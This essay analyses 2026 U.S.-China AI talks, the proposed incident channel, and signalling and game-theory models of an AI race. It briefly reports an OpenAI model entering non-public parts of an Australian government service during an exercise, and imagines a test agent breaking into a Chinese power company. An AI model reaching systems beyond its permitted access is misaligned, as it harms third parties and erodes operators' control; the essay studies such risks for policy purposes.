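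CSIS noted soon afterwards that China had given no date and that Washington had issued no similar statement. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that the two sides had discussed working together on shared safety standards. But that remark didn't commit the American government to regular talks, so for several months the dialogue appeared only in China's account.

One possible reason is that the two governments want different things from such talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares how they staffed an earlier round. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, with officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's planning agency, internet regulator, and science and industry ministries had only supporting roles. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks partly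 as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, a purpose it had once used climate talks for.

If that was still true in 2026, Beijing's eagerness to announce a dialogue is weak evidence of concern about frontier AI, because it may have wanted another regular meeting with the Americans, whatever the subject. Such a dialogue could still be useful, since officials who meet for diplomatic reasons can end up discussing real dangers. But the Chinese ministries with power over AI would have to do more than support the diplomats.

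### Washington in September: two names for one dialogue

Trump lowered expectations before the second meeting. On September 24, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he expected no moves toward guardrails at the summit. His claim about China's position is an American account and no substitute for a statement from Beijing.

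By the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments had nevertheless agreed to create a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the agreement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
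| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next talks | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The texts are close enough to show that both governments were describing the same deal. In September, unlike in May, Washington confirmed what Beijing announced, so the agreement is much better established than one that only one side reported.

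Some differences in wording could still matter. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump applies "super intelligence" to AI in general, so the two terms may cover the same systems. But the published texts leave room for an American official to read "SI incidents" as only those involving the most advanced models, and for a Chinese official to include a flood of fake videos made with an ordinary one.

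"By November" is also looser than "in November". It could mean before November began or at any time before it ended, whereas Xinhua's wording points to that month alone. The South Korean news agency Yonhap, whose report The Korea Times carried, thought the White House was probably referring to the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. If so, a conversation between Trump and Xi might count as the next round, which would disappoint officials who expected a separate meeting of specialists.

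### Shenzhen in November: what did the leaders agree?

Xi and Trump met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year, and they also discussed trade and Iran (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Xinhua published at least two English versions of its readout. In both, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and to keep AI "under human control". Xinhua did not list this proposal among the two sides' agreements. It said they had agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a broad phrase that the White House had also used in May.

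Outsiders could easily read too much into the English wording, which changed between versions. China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reprinted the earlier version, in which Xi mentioned AI's "safety risks". Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) carried a fuller version the next morning, in which the phrase was "security risks". An editor had probably just changed the translation of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. An analyst who had only one version could have concluded that Xi meant accidents, or that he meant spies and hackers, depending on the version.

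In the fuller version, Trump also calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used the American term when it reported Trump's words but kept "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. This suggests that Beijing had not adopted "super intelligence" itself, despite the White House's claim in September.

Some reports said that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither Xinhua version. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces it to Trump's interview with NBC. He said both sides thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. The headline therefore presented a vague shared wish as an agreement. Trump's remarks still marked a change,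 because two months earlier he had expected no moves toward guardrails.

The White House does not appear to have issued a fact sheet on Shenzhen like the one from September. *ICYMI* (2026) ("in case you missed it"), a post on its website, promoted one of Trump's interviews. The American account of what the leaders agreed about AI therefore comes mostly from interviews, which officials don't draft and check as carefully as a readout.

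In one of those interviews, on November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent also described the commitment more narrowly, saying neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. That version could allow AI to choose targets in a small operation, or in a major one that a human had started.

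Xinhua reported only Xi's general line about human control, which doesn't mention the military. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but no Chinese official has confirmed his account. The AI dialogue was in the same position in May, when only one government had announced it.

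It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua version mentions the dialogue, and no announcement of a separate round had come to light by early December. Officials may have met without publicity, or they may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round, in which case it would have been only part of an hour-long meeting on many subjects.

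### How the incident channel is supposed to work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into computers at a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might mistake it for a government attack. With a channel, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and explain what it was doing to stop the agent. Beijing could do the same if a Chinese system went wrong. The channel's main purpose is to stop one government from retaliating for something the other did not intend.

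Bessent said in a speech in New York on November 10 that the aim was for either government to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving one of its models. He also expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced systems before release and how to keep humans in charge of important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics, so they may have been only American hopes for the agenda.

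Work on the channel moved slowly. The White House announced the agreement in September, but a week later *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. Officials were still developing it on November 12. This suggests that the leaders agreed to a channel before their officials had worked out how it would operate.

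The most important open question is what counts as an incident. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the original proposal as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security, which leaves a lot to each government's judgment. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients or clients. It isn't clear whether such a case would require a warning to Beijing, since China was not affected but the same kind of behaviour could affect a Chinese system next time.

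A low threshold for warnings would bring more information, but serious warnings might get lost among minor ones. Raising the threshold would avoid this but let a government stay silent about early signs of a new danger. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since each warning could reveal a weakness or show a rival what a new model can do.

Public statements also leave unclear who would staff the channel. In the United States, the Treasury Department has led the public effort, but AI companies and security agencies have most of the knowledge needed to judge an incident. In China, the foreign ministry usually handles such contacts, but the CAC and the Ministry of State Security know more about dangerous models and cyberattacks. An alert may come too late to prevent a mistake if the official who receives it can't explain it or quickly pass it to someone who can. Each government also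 needs the company involved to report the incident before it can warn anyone.

Officials have not said what should happen after an alert, either. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the plan with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for sending a warning or common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. A government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could also use the channel to blame a runaway AI. Neither government has described a way to check such a claim.

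Distrust could limit what the governments are willing to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested they could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The governments plan to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This could help both sides recognise a dangerous model, and would make it easier to later agree on what deserves an alert.

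### What neither government promised about pace

Neither government's published accounts of the three meetings include a promise to slow the development of more capable AI, or an agreement to limit the compute in a training run, postpone a model, or tell the other before starting a very large run. An incident channel would work the same way whether the two countries were racing to develop more capable AI or had stopped.

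The American government was no keener to slow down than the Chinese government was. Bessent said, in the interview where he described the military understanding, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments' views on pace were closer to each other than to Amodei's. Washington made no promise to slow down that Beijing could have matched, though Beijing's critics can fairly say that it made no such promise either.

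Bessent's proposed discussion of checks before release is the subject closest to the pace of AI development. If both governments made these checks compulsory, they could keep an unsafe model off the market for weeks or months. But a company could keep working on its next model while it waited for permission to release the last one, unless the checks also covered training and internal use.

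## When should a statement of restraint be believed?

Even if Beijing had promised to slow down in 2026, foreign governments would have had to decide whether to believe it. A government that intends to race gains from making such a promise if its rivals relax. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the Cold War, mostly with armies and wars in mind. They usually advise asking how much a government that didn't mean its promise would lose by making it.

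### Messages and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated two kinds of evidence about what a government will do. He used "signals" only for messages. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that a government can send these easily whether or not they are true. The other kind, which he called indices, is behaviour that would take too much sacrifice to fake, or that is too basic to how a government works to be faked.

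In Jervis's terms, Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 was a message, while the price of Nvidia servers in mainland China is an index, because nobody set it to impress foreigners. The price shows how badly Chinese companies want compute, but not what the Politburo wants.

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Cheap talk can still be useful when neither side gains by lying, as when two governments both want to avoid an accidental war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, argues that officials who stress the same aims for years also provide some evidence of those aims, even though everyone knows that diplomats speak strategically.

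### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two main ways leaders can make their statements more credible. They can sink costs, which means spending something now that they won't get back, for example by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they break their word. They usually do this by making a commitment in front of people who can punish them.

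Tying hands penalizes a government only if it breaks its word, so an honest government has less to lose by doing it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, but argues that in practice states avoid binding themselves.

In Fearon's model nobody bluffs, because sending the signal would leave a bluffer worse off. This result depends on treating the two kinds of cost separately. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible in a model where mobilising troops both costs money and makes victory more likely. Most real acts also have several effects. For example, when Beijing turns down Nvidia's chips, it loses compute but helps its own chipmakers.

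In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more types of costly signal by asking when a government bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. CSET applied all four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*.

| Type of cost | When the government pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms |
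| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Installment | Later | No | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it can win some of the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can understand |

An act's credibility depends on the size of its cost as well as the type. China already makes public chatbots register, for example, but a government racing for AGI would hardly notice the expense. In Quek's experiments, large sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a message more believable than a free one, but small ones didn't. Only reducible costs helped even when they were small. The experiments didn't test whether people were right to believe the messages.

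### Why restraint is harder to prove than resolve

Much of this theory was first developed to explain threats. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that promises of restraint are harder to make believable. A state can look willing to fight by building up its army, which also makes it stronger. To look peaceful, it usually has to give something up, which may expose it to other enemies. Honest governments therefore make only weak gestures, which dishonest ones can copy.

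Rising powers have a further reason to behave well while they are weak. In the early 2000s, Yoder recalls, some American observers noticed that even a hostile China would have cooperated with the United States, because cooperation kept its economy growing. Its good behaviour was therefore little evidence of what it would do later.

AI could make the problem worse. Patell and Guest consider a country that expects powerful AI to let it dominate all others. If it is aggressive, it will accept almost any loss up front to stop its rivals from attacking first, because it expects to gain much more later. It may even accept larger losses than a peaceful country would, in which case its rivals can't use sunk costs to tell the two apart. Even a sincere promise may not last, since leaders are replaced, and overwhelming power can change a leader's aims.

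The same reasoning applies to China, but how strongly it applies depends on how much Chinese leaders expect to gain from winning. They have shown little sign of believing that whoever builds AGI first will dominate permanently. If they are racing for something smaller, such as commercial leadership, a large sacrifice is better evidence of restraint than it would be if they expected permanent dominance. In either case, a sacrifice is most convincing when they give up something they need to race.

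### Can a one-party state tie its hands?

An audience cost is the punishment a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Voters in a democracy can remove a leader, and so can senior officials in a one-party state. The Soviet leadership, for example, removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Scholars long assumed that democracies were better at creating audience costs because of their voters. For officials to create them, they must be able to organise without the leader catching them, and foreigners must see that the leader is vulnerable.

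The record of military disputes from 1946 to 1999 supports this view. When a democracy or a single-party state made a threat or used force, the other side responded militarily an estimated 27 percent of the time. The estimate was 48 percent for personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the security services and access to high office. Foreign governments apparently took single-party states as seriously as democracies, and took personalist rulers less seriously.

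China is formally a single-party state, but Xi has removed top generals and holds far more personal power than his recent predecessors did. If no group of officials could remove him, he couldn't make a promise more believable by risking his position on it. The dispute data end more than a decade before he took power, so they can't show how foreigners now judge Chinese commitments.

Ordinary citizens can also make a policy politically riskier for the government. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss studied how China handled nationalist protests between 1978 and 2012. Such protests are politically damaging to repress and can turn against the government, so allowing them shows that Beijing is serious about a dispute, according to *Powerful Patriots*, ChinaFile's summary of her book. Repressing them is a credible reassurance, because the government gives up political support at home for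 the sake of cooperation abroad.

However, the Chinese public tolerates some empty threats. In survey experiments in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing.

All this evidence concerns threats and territorial disputes, while a promise to slow AI would be a concession. If Beijing broke such a promise and produced a better model than the Americans had, many Chinese citizens might be pleased. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Patell and Guest cite an experiment by Takei in which audience costs did make assurances credible, so the question remains open. On balance, public opinion probably does more to make Beijing's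 refusals believable than its promises.

Weiss's work suggests that if Beijing wanted a slowdown, it could also show this by telling state media to stop attacking the idea and by accepting the anger of nationalists. In September 2026 the *Global Times* instead attacked Amodei's proposal.

### How far should one answer change an estimate?

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China is a committed racer, a state that would race whatever its rival did. The analyst sees a 60 percent chance that China is a conditional restrainer, which would hold back if it expected the United States to do the same but doesn't trust the Americans.

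China then refuses to slow down. A racer would almost certainly refuse, so the analyst gives this a probability of 0.95. A distrustful restrainer would probably refuse too, so that gets 0.80. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, compares how often each type would produce the refusal:

- China is a racer and refuses: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38
- China is a restrainer and refuses: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
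- Chance that China is a racer, given the refusal: 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.48) = 0.44

The estimate rises only from 40 to about 44 percent, because both types would usually give the same answer.

Suppose China had instead agreed to let foreign inspectors into its large training sites. A racer would rarely agree to this, so the analyst gives it a probability of 0.05. A restrainer might agree despite its distrust, so the analyst gives that 0.40.

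- China is a racer and accepts: 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02
- China is a restrainer and accepts: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24
- Chance that China is a racer, given the acceptance: 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.24) = 0.08

If a country accepts inspection, the estimated probability that it is racing falls from 40 to about 8 percent, because a restrainer is eight times as likely as a racer to accept. Refusing a slowdown is weaker evidence, since a racer is only about 1.2 times as likely as a restrainer to refuse.

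These results depend heavily on the assumed probabilities.

| What China does | Probability if a racer | Probability if a restrainer | New estimate that China is a racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to slow down | 0.95 | 0.80 | 44 percent |
| Refuses a fairer offer, which a restrainer would often accept | 0.95 | 0.40 | 61 percent |
| Accepts inspection | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 percent |
| Accepts inspection that a racer expects to evade | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25 percent |
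| Accepts inspection, though a restrainer greatly fears spying | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25 percent |
| Refuses inspection | 0.95 | 0.60 | 51 percent |

A better American offer would make a Chinese refusal more informative, because distrust would be a less likely explanation. The 2026 refusals were responses to an offer that came with tighter chip controls and had no backing from the American government, so they belong near the top of the table.

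The assumed 5 percent chance that a racer would accept inspection may also be too low. If inspections were mutual, Chinese experts would see American sites, and a racer that trailed the Americans might value that enough to risk being inspected.

Two people who start with very different estimates can also use the calculation. If one starts at 20 percent and the other at 70, the refusal to slow down moves them to about 23 and 73 percent, so they disagree as much as before. Acceptance of inspection would move them to about 3 and 23 percent.

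The five Chinese refusals came from two ministries and several researchers answering the same American essay within the same party line, so they provide much less than five separate pieces of evidence. An analyst who treated them as independent would count the same evidence several times and raise the estimate from 40 to 61 percent.

The example also leaves out other motives China might have. China might want AI for economic growth, have little interest in the frontier, and still refuse because it dislikes foreign limits on its industry. If a China with those motives would refuse more often than the distrustful restrainer, including it in the example would make a refusal even weaker evidence of racing.

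### What would a racer lose by imitating each act?

The same comparison applies to actions China has taken or might take. The table ranks five of them from least to most credible as evidence of pace restraint.

| Chinese act | What a committed racer would lose by imitating it | Value as evidence of pace restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches about AI's dangers | Almost nothing | Very weak |
| The AI rules now in force | Some engineers' time and a few months before a public launch | Very weak |
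| Publishing model weights | Exclusive use of the published models | Weak |
| Forgoing advanced foreign chips | Training capacity in the near term | Moderate against a short race, weak against a long one |
| Joining inspections of large training sites | The ability to train in secret | Strong, if inspectors can find hidden sites |

A statement of restraint is more believable when its audience has to act on it. Xi can tell foreigners at a conference that AI must stay under human control and still change nothing at home. If he told party officials to slow the training of more capable models, many would obey, so a leader trying to win an AI race would damage his own country's programme by giving that order. Xi's known remarks on loss of control contain no such instruction.

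A government racing to build advanced AI would give up little by keeping China's existing rules, because none limits how capable a model a company may train. It would give up much more by adopting a binding cap on training runs. But it could announce a cap and secretly exempt one favoured laboratory, so foreigners would need some way to check that the cap applied to everyone.

A company that publishes a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, lets anyone run, study and alter the model. While China trails, a government racing for the lead gives up little by allowing this, because American companies already have better models and Chinese companies gain users. It would give up far more if China took the lead and its companies kept publishing their best models. Even then, publication would mainly be evidence against a race for exclusive control. It wouldn't show that China was slowing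 AI development, because published models help everyone build the next one. So far, companies also appear to have made most of these choices themselves, rather than the government.

Forgoing chips is a bigger sacrifice. A government that expected AGI within two years would be unlikely to leave Nvidia's H200s in storage in Hong Kong if it could bring them in. A government preparing for a race in the 2030s might leave them there, because refusing them sends customers to Chinese chipmakers. Quek's reducible costs make a promise believable because a government that keeps its word recovers them. But Beijing would recover what it lost by forgoing chips through building a strong chip industry, which would be just as useful for racing later.

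Inspection takes away the concealment that every large secret programme needs. But as Patell and Guest explain for the American case, outsiders would have to confirm both that the AI systems they know about are what the government says they are and that no others exist. Confirming the second might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country. If inspectors could visit only the sites that China declared, China could still race by training systems elsewhere, so it would give up much less by agreeing to inspection.

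Inspection would also expose some of an honest government's commercial and military secrets, so a refusal wouldn't prove that China was racing. The 2026 summits produced no agreement on inspections, and Beijing's silence about them isn't a refusal. Several years of access would be much better evidence of restraint than a first visit, because inspection is an installment cost, which a government can stop bearing. China could admit inspectors while it was behind and expel them once it had caught up.

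### Honest evidence about the wrong question

One objection is that this ranking undervalues domestic rules. Officials wrote China's chatbot rules for Chinese companies, so they had little reason to use them to mislead foreigners. The rules are closer to what Jervis calls an index than to a message. They do show reliably that Beijing will accept some commercial cost to keep political control of what chatbots say.

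Sincere evidence about one aim may reveal nothing about another. Yoder gives the example of China's push for control of the South China Sea. China could be seeking natural resources, military power, control of shipping or a way to satisfy its national identity, and only some of these aims threaten important American interests. Chinese AI rules raise the same question. Baidu's long wait for a chatbot licence was a real setback, but it had to do with controlling content, not the pace of AI development.

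A government can also exploit this confusion. Yoder notes that Nazi Germany reassured the Allies in the 1930s by claiming that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. China could similarly present its content rules as proof that it takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Indices also become less reliable once a government knows that foreigners watch them, because it has a reason to stage them.

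Observers can also make the opposite mistake and take a limited aim for a hostile one. In the late 19th century, Britain struggled to tell whether a rising, protectionist United States would support an open world economy. The two countries also had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere. Yoder argues that once these were settled in America's favor, the two countries' remaining goals were largely compatible. China's drive to make its own chips could likewise come from fear of being cut off, without any plan to overtake others.

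Signals don't affect all observers alike, so even a clear act may not persuade everyone. Leaders and intelligence agencies, for example, often look for different evidence. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's methods changed how resolved members of Israel's parliament thought another country was. But the experiment tested resolve, so it doesn't show that the methods would work as well for a promise of restraint.

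With AI, foreigners may also mistake a company's problem for a government's decision. CSET warns that companies and governments can differ on how much they stand to lose from the same act, and that not all signals are intentional. For example, a company may release a model late because it is short of chips, not because Beijing ordered a delay.

CSET adds that signals can reinforce or contradict one another. Beijing could therefore make a costly act of restraint easier to interpret by adding a second one that the same unrelated motive wouldn't explain. For example, self-reliance is enough to explain why China would turn down Nvidia's chips, but not why it would also unilaterally limit the size of training runs.

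## How does doubt about China's aims change models of an AI race?

A government deciding whether to race needs to estimate how likely China is to race, and also to compare what it would lose by holding back while China raced with what it would gain if neither country raced. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, makes this comparison by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, so any numbers are only illustrations.

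### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

People who think the United States must race often describe its situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns payoffs to this view to criticise it. A state gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back.

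Swapping the 4 and the 3 produces a different game, the assurance game. These are the payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Now each state does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it, and a mutual race is also stable because neither wants to stop first.

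The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether a state would rather win alone or have nobody race. A committed racer would rather win alone, and a conditional restrainer would rather have nobody race. Which game the United States and China are playing therefore depends on what their leaders want, which outsiders can't observe directly. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) puts both types of state into one model, where each state knows its own type but can only assign a probability to its rival's.

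### How much doubt can a state afford?

Suppose a conditional restrainer has the payoffs in the table and thinks its rival will race with probability p. Its average payoffs are:

- Holding back: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p
- Racing: 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

If p is the chance that the rival races, holding back is better when 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, which is when p is below one third. At 20 percent, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 40 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so even a state that sincerely prefers restraint should race, although its rival will probably hold back.

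The threshold moves when the payoffs change.

| Payoffs | Holding back | Racing | Hold back if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 − 4p | 3 − p | One third |
| Being left behind costs −2 instead of 0 | 4 − 6p | 3 − p | One fifth |
| A mutual race is worth 1 instead of 2 | 4 − 4p | 3 − 2p | One half |

In general, the threshold is G ÷ (G + L). G is what a state gains by holding back if its rival does the same (4 − 3 = 1 in the original table). L is what it loses by holding back if its rival races (2 − 0 = 2).

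Two people can therefore agree about China and still disagree about racing. If both think there is a 25 percent chance that China will race, the one who uses the first row will want to hold back, while the one who uses the second row, and so fears being left behind more, will want to race. Someone who thinks a mutual race would be dangerous even for the winner can tolerate more doubt about China before choosing to race, because they would gain less by joining.

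### When each side doubts the other

China has to make the same calculation about the United States. Suppose both countries are conditional restrainers with the original payoffs. The United States sees a 25 percent chance that China is a committed racer, so it would hold back. China sees a 40 percent chance that the United States is one, which is high enough for China to race. If the United States knows how suspicious China is, it expects China to race and races too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when either state is suspicious enough, a mutual race is the only equilibrium, even if both would prefer peace.

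Uncertainty about the other side's suspicion can have the same effect. Suppose each country sees only a 25 percent chance that the other is a committed racer, but neither knows the other's estimate. Washington thinks that if Beijing is a restrainer, there is a 20 percent chance that it distrusts America enough to race anyway. Washington then puts the total chance of China racing at 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40, above the one-third threshold. If Beijing reasons the same way, both race. Any chance of such distrust above about 11 percent would be enough.

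China is therefore more likely to race than it is to be a committed racer. Even if China accepted inspections and the probability that it is a committed racer fell to 8 percent, as in the earlier updating example, Washington would still need some idea of what Beijing believed about America to judge whether China would race.

Beijing has reason to be suspicious of Washington's aims. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which expresses a wish to win more clearly than any known public statement by Xi. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to race would be unlikely to do. So a Chinese analyst has mixed evidence too, but more of it points to a race.

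Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that such fears can arise without prejudice or poor reasoning. A state can rationally become more afraid when its rival builds up its forces, because an aggressive rival would be more likely to do so. But Kydd later concluded that conflicts between two states that only wanted security were probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improved. On this view, if two countries are racing, at least one of them probably wants more than security.

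Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree, because Kydd's result comes from a game that the states play only once. In their own model, states act repeatedly and sometimes misread each other. The states can eventually return to cooperation if both know about a misreading, but the conflict can become permanent if only one side knows what it saw. Permanent conflict can remain fairly likely even when misreadings are very rare.

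Suppose American intelligence mistakes a large Chinese cloud data centre for a frontier training site, and Washington speeds up its own programme. Beijing doesn't know about the mistake, so it sees an unprovoked American push and speeds up too, which seems to confirm the original intelligence report. Kydd's reassuring result is also harder to apply to AI in China because it depends partly on good information, and foreign researchers have lost access to some of their best sources.

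### The security dilemma in AI

These models formalise the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, who later wrote that each side had seen the other's prewar arms purchases as hostile.

American chip controls and China's reaction fit this pattern. Washington imposes the controls partly for American security, and they give Beijing more reason to make its own chips. American officials can then see Chinese chipmaking as preparation for a race, which makes tighter controls seem justified.

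The problem is worse when a rival can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The same computing cluster could serve hospitals, find flaws in the country's own software, or train a model for attacking other countries. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Two governments could therefore each believe that the other was ahead.

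But a security dilemma explains only a race that neither side wanted. A government trying to dominate through AI would also build its own chips and call this self-protection. Chinese behaviour that fits the security dilemma is therefore weak evidence that China would stop racing if it felt safe.

### Where the payoffs come from

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, derive the choice of game from four quantities. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the greater risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

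(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, that gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Each country then races whatever the other does if the shared cost is 1, but the game becomes an assurance game if the cost is 3. So despite its title, the study finds a prisoner's dilemma only when the reward for being first outweighs the added danger.

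Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all these quantities and judge them alike, so their model leaves out doubt about aims. We can add that doubt using the earlier threshold. In the assurance version, a country gains 3 − 2 = 1 by holding back if its rival also holds back, and loses 2 if its rival races. It should again hold back only if the chance of the rival racing is below one third. If the shared cost were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would be one half.

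China's choice depends on how large its leaders think these quantities are. A leader who shared the Tencent scientist's confidence in copying proven methods would expect B to be close to A. The *Qiushi* warning about an "intelligence explosion" suggests that both A and c are large, so it doesn't show which game its readers think they are in.

In a second version of RAND's model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn money from lesser AI until it does. With the assurance payoffs above and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint fails if accelerating alone earns more than about 0.11 extra per round. At a 50 percent chance, restraint can hold even if that extra gain is as high as 1. If leaders fear AGI enough, they may find it easier to hold back when it is close. In the prisoner's dilemma version, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer.

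A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, considers the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If that disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, building the AI alone is worse than nobody building it once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post correctly points out that fear of losing doesn't affect these thresholds, but it does affect how much doubt about a rival's plans should lead a state to pause. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent and losing the race is as bad as winning is good. A state should pause unless it sees more than a 56 percent chance that its rival will build. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that figure falls to 38 percent.

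Katzke and Futerman (2024) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model because they think a race to superintelligence would endanger its participants through war or loss of control. Root (2026) argues in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation. These arguments depend on leaders believing in the danger. If Chinese leaders wanted to win and thought the chance of disaster was negligible, they would behave as committed racers even if the true chance was high.

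Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoffs from racing, arguing that a race would increase the danger and that its winner might not gain a decisive advantage. In their revised table, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, holding back is never better than racing. The two are equal if the rival is certain to hold back, and racing is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

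Their argument works better if the rival can react, and they think it would. If China were 90 percent likely to race when America raced, racing would be worth 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 1.2 to America in their revised table. Holding back would be better as long as it kept the chance of China racing below 60 percent. This requires China to see, in time to respond, that America is holding back.

### When more information makes a race more dangerous

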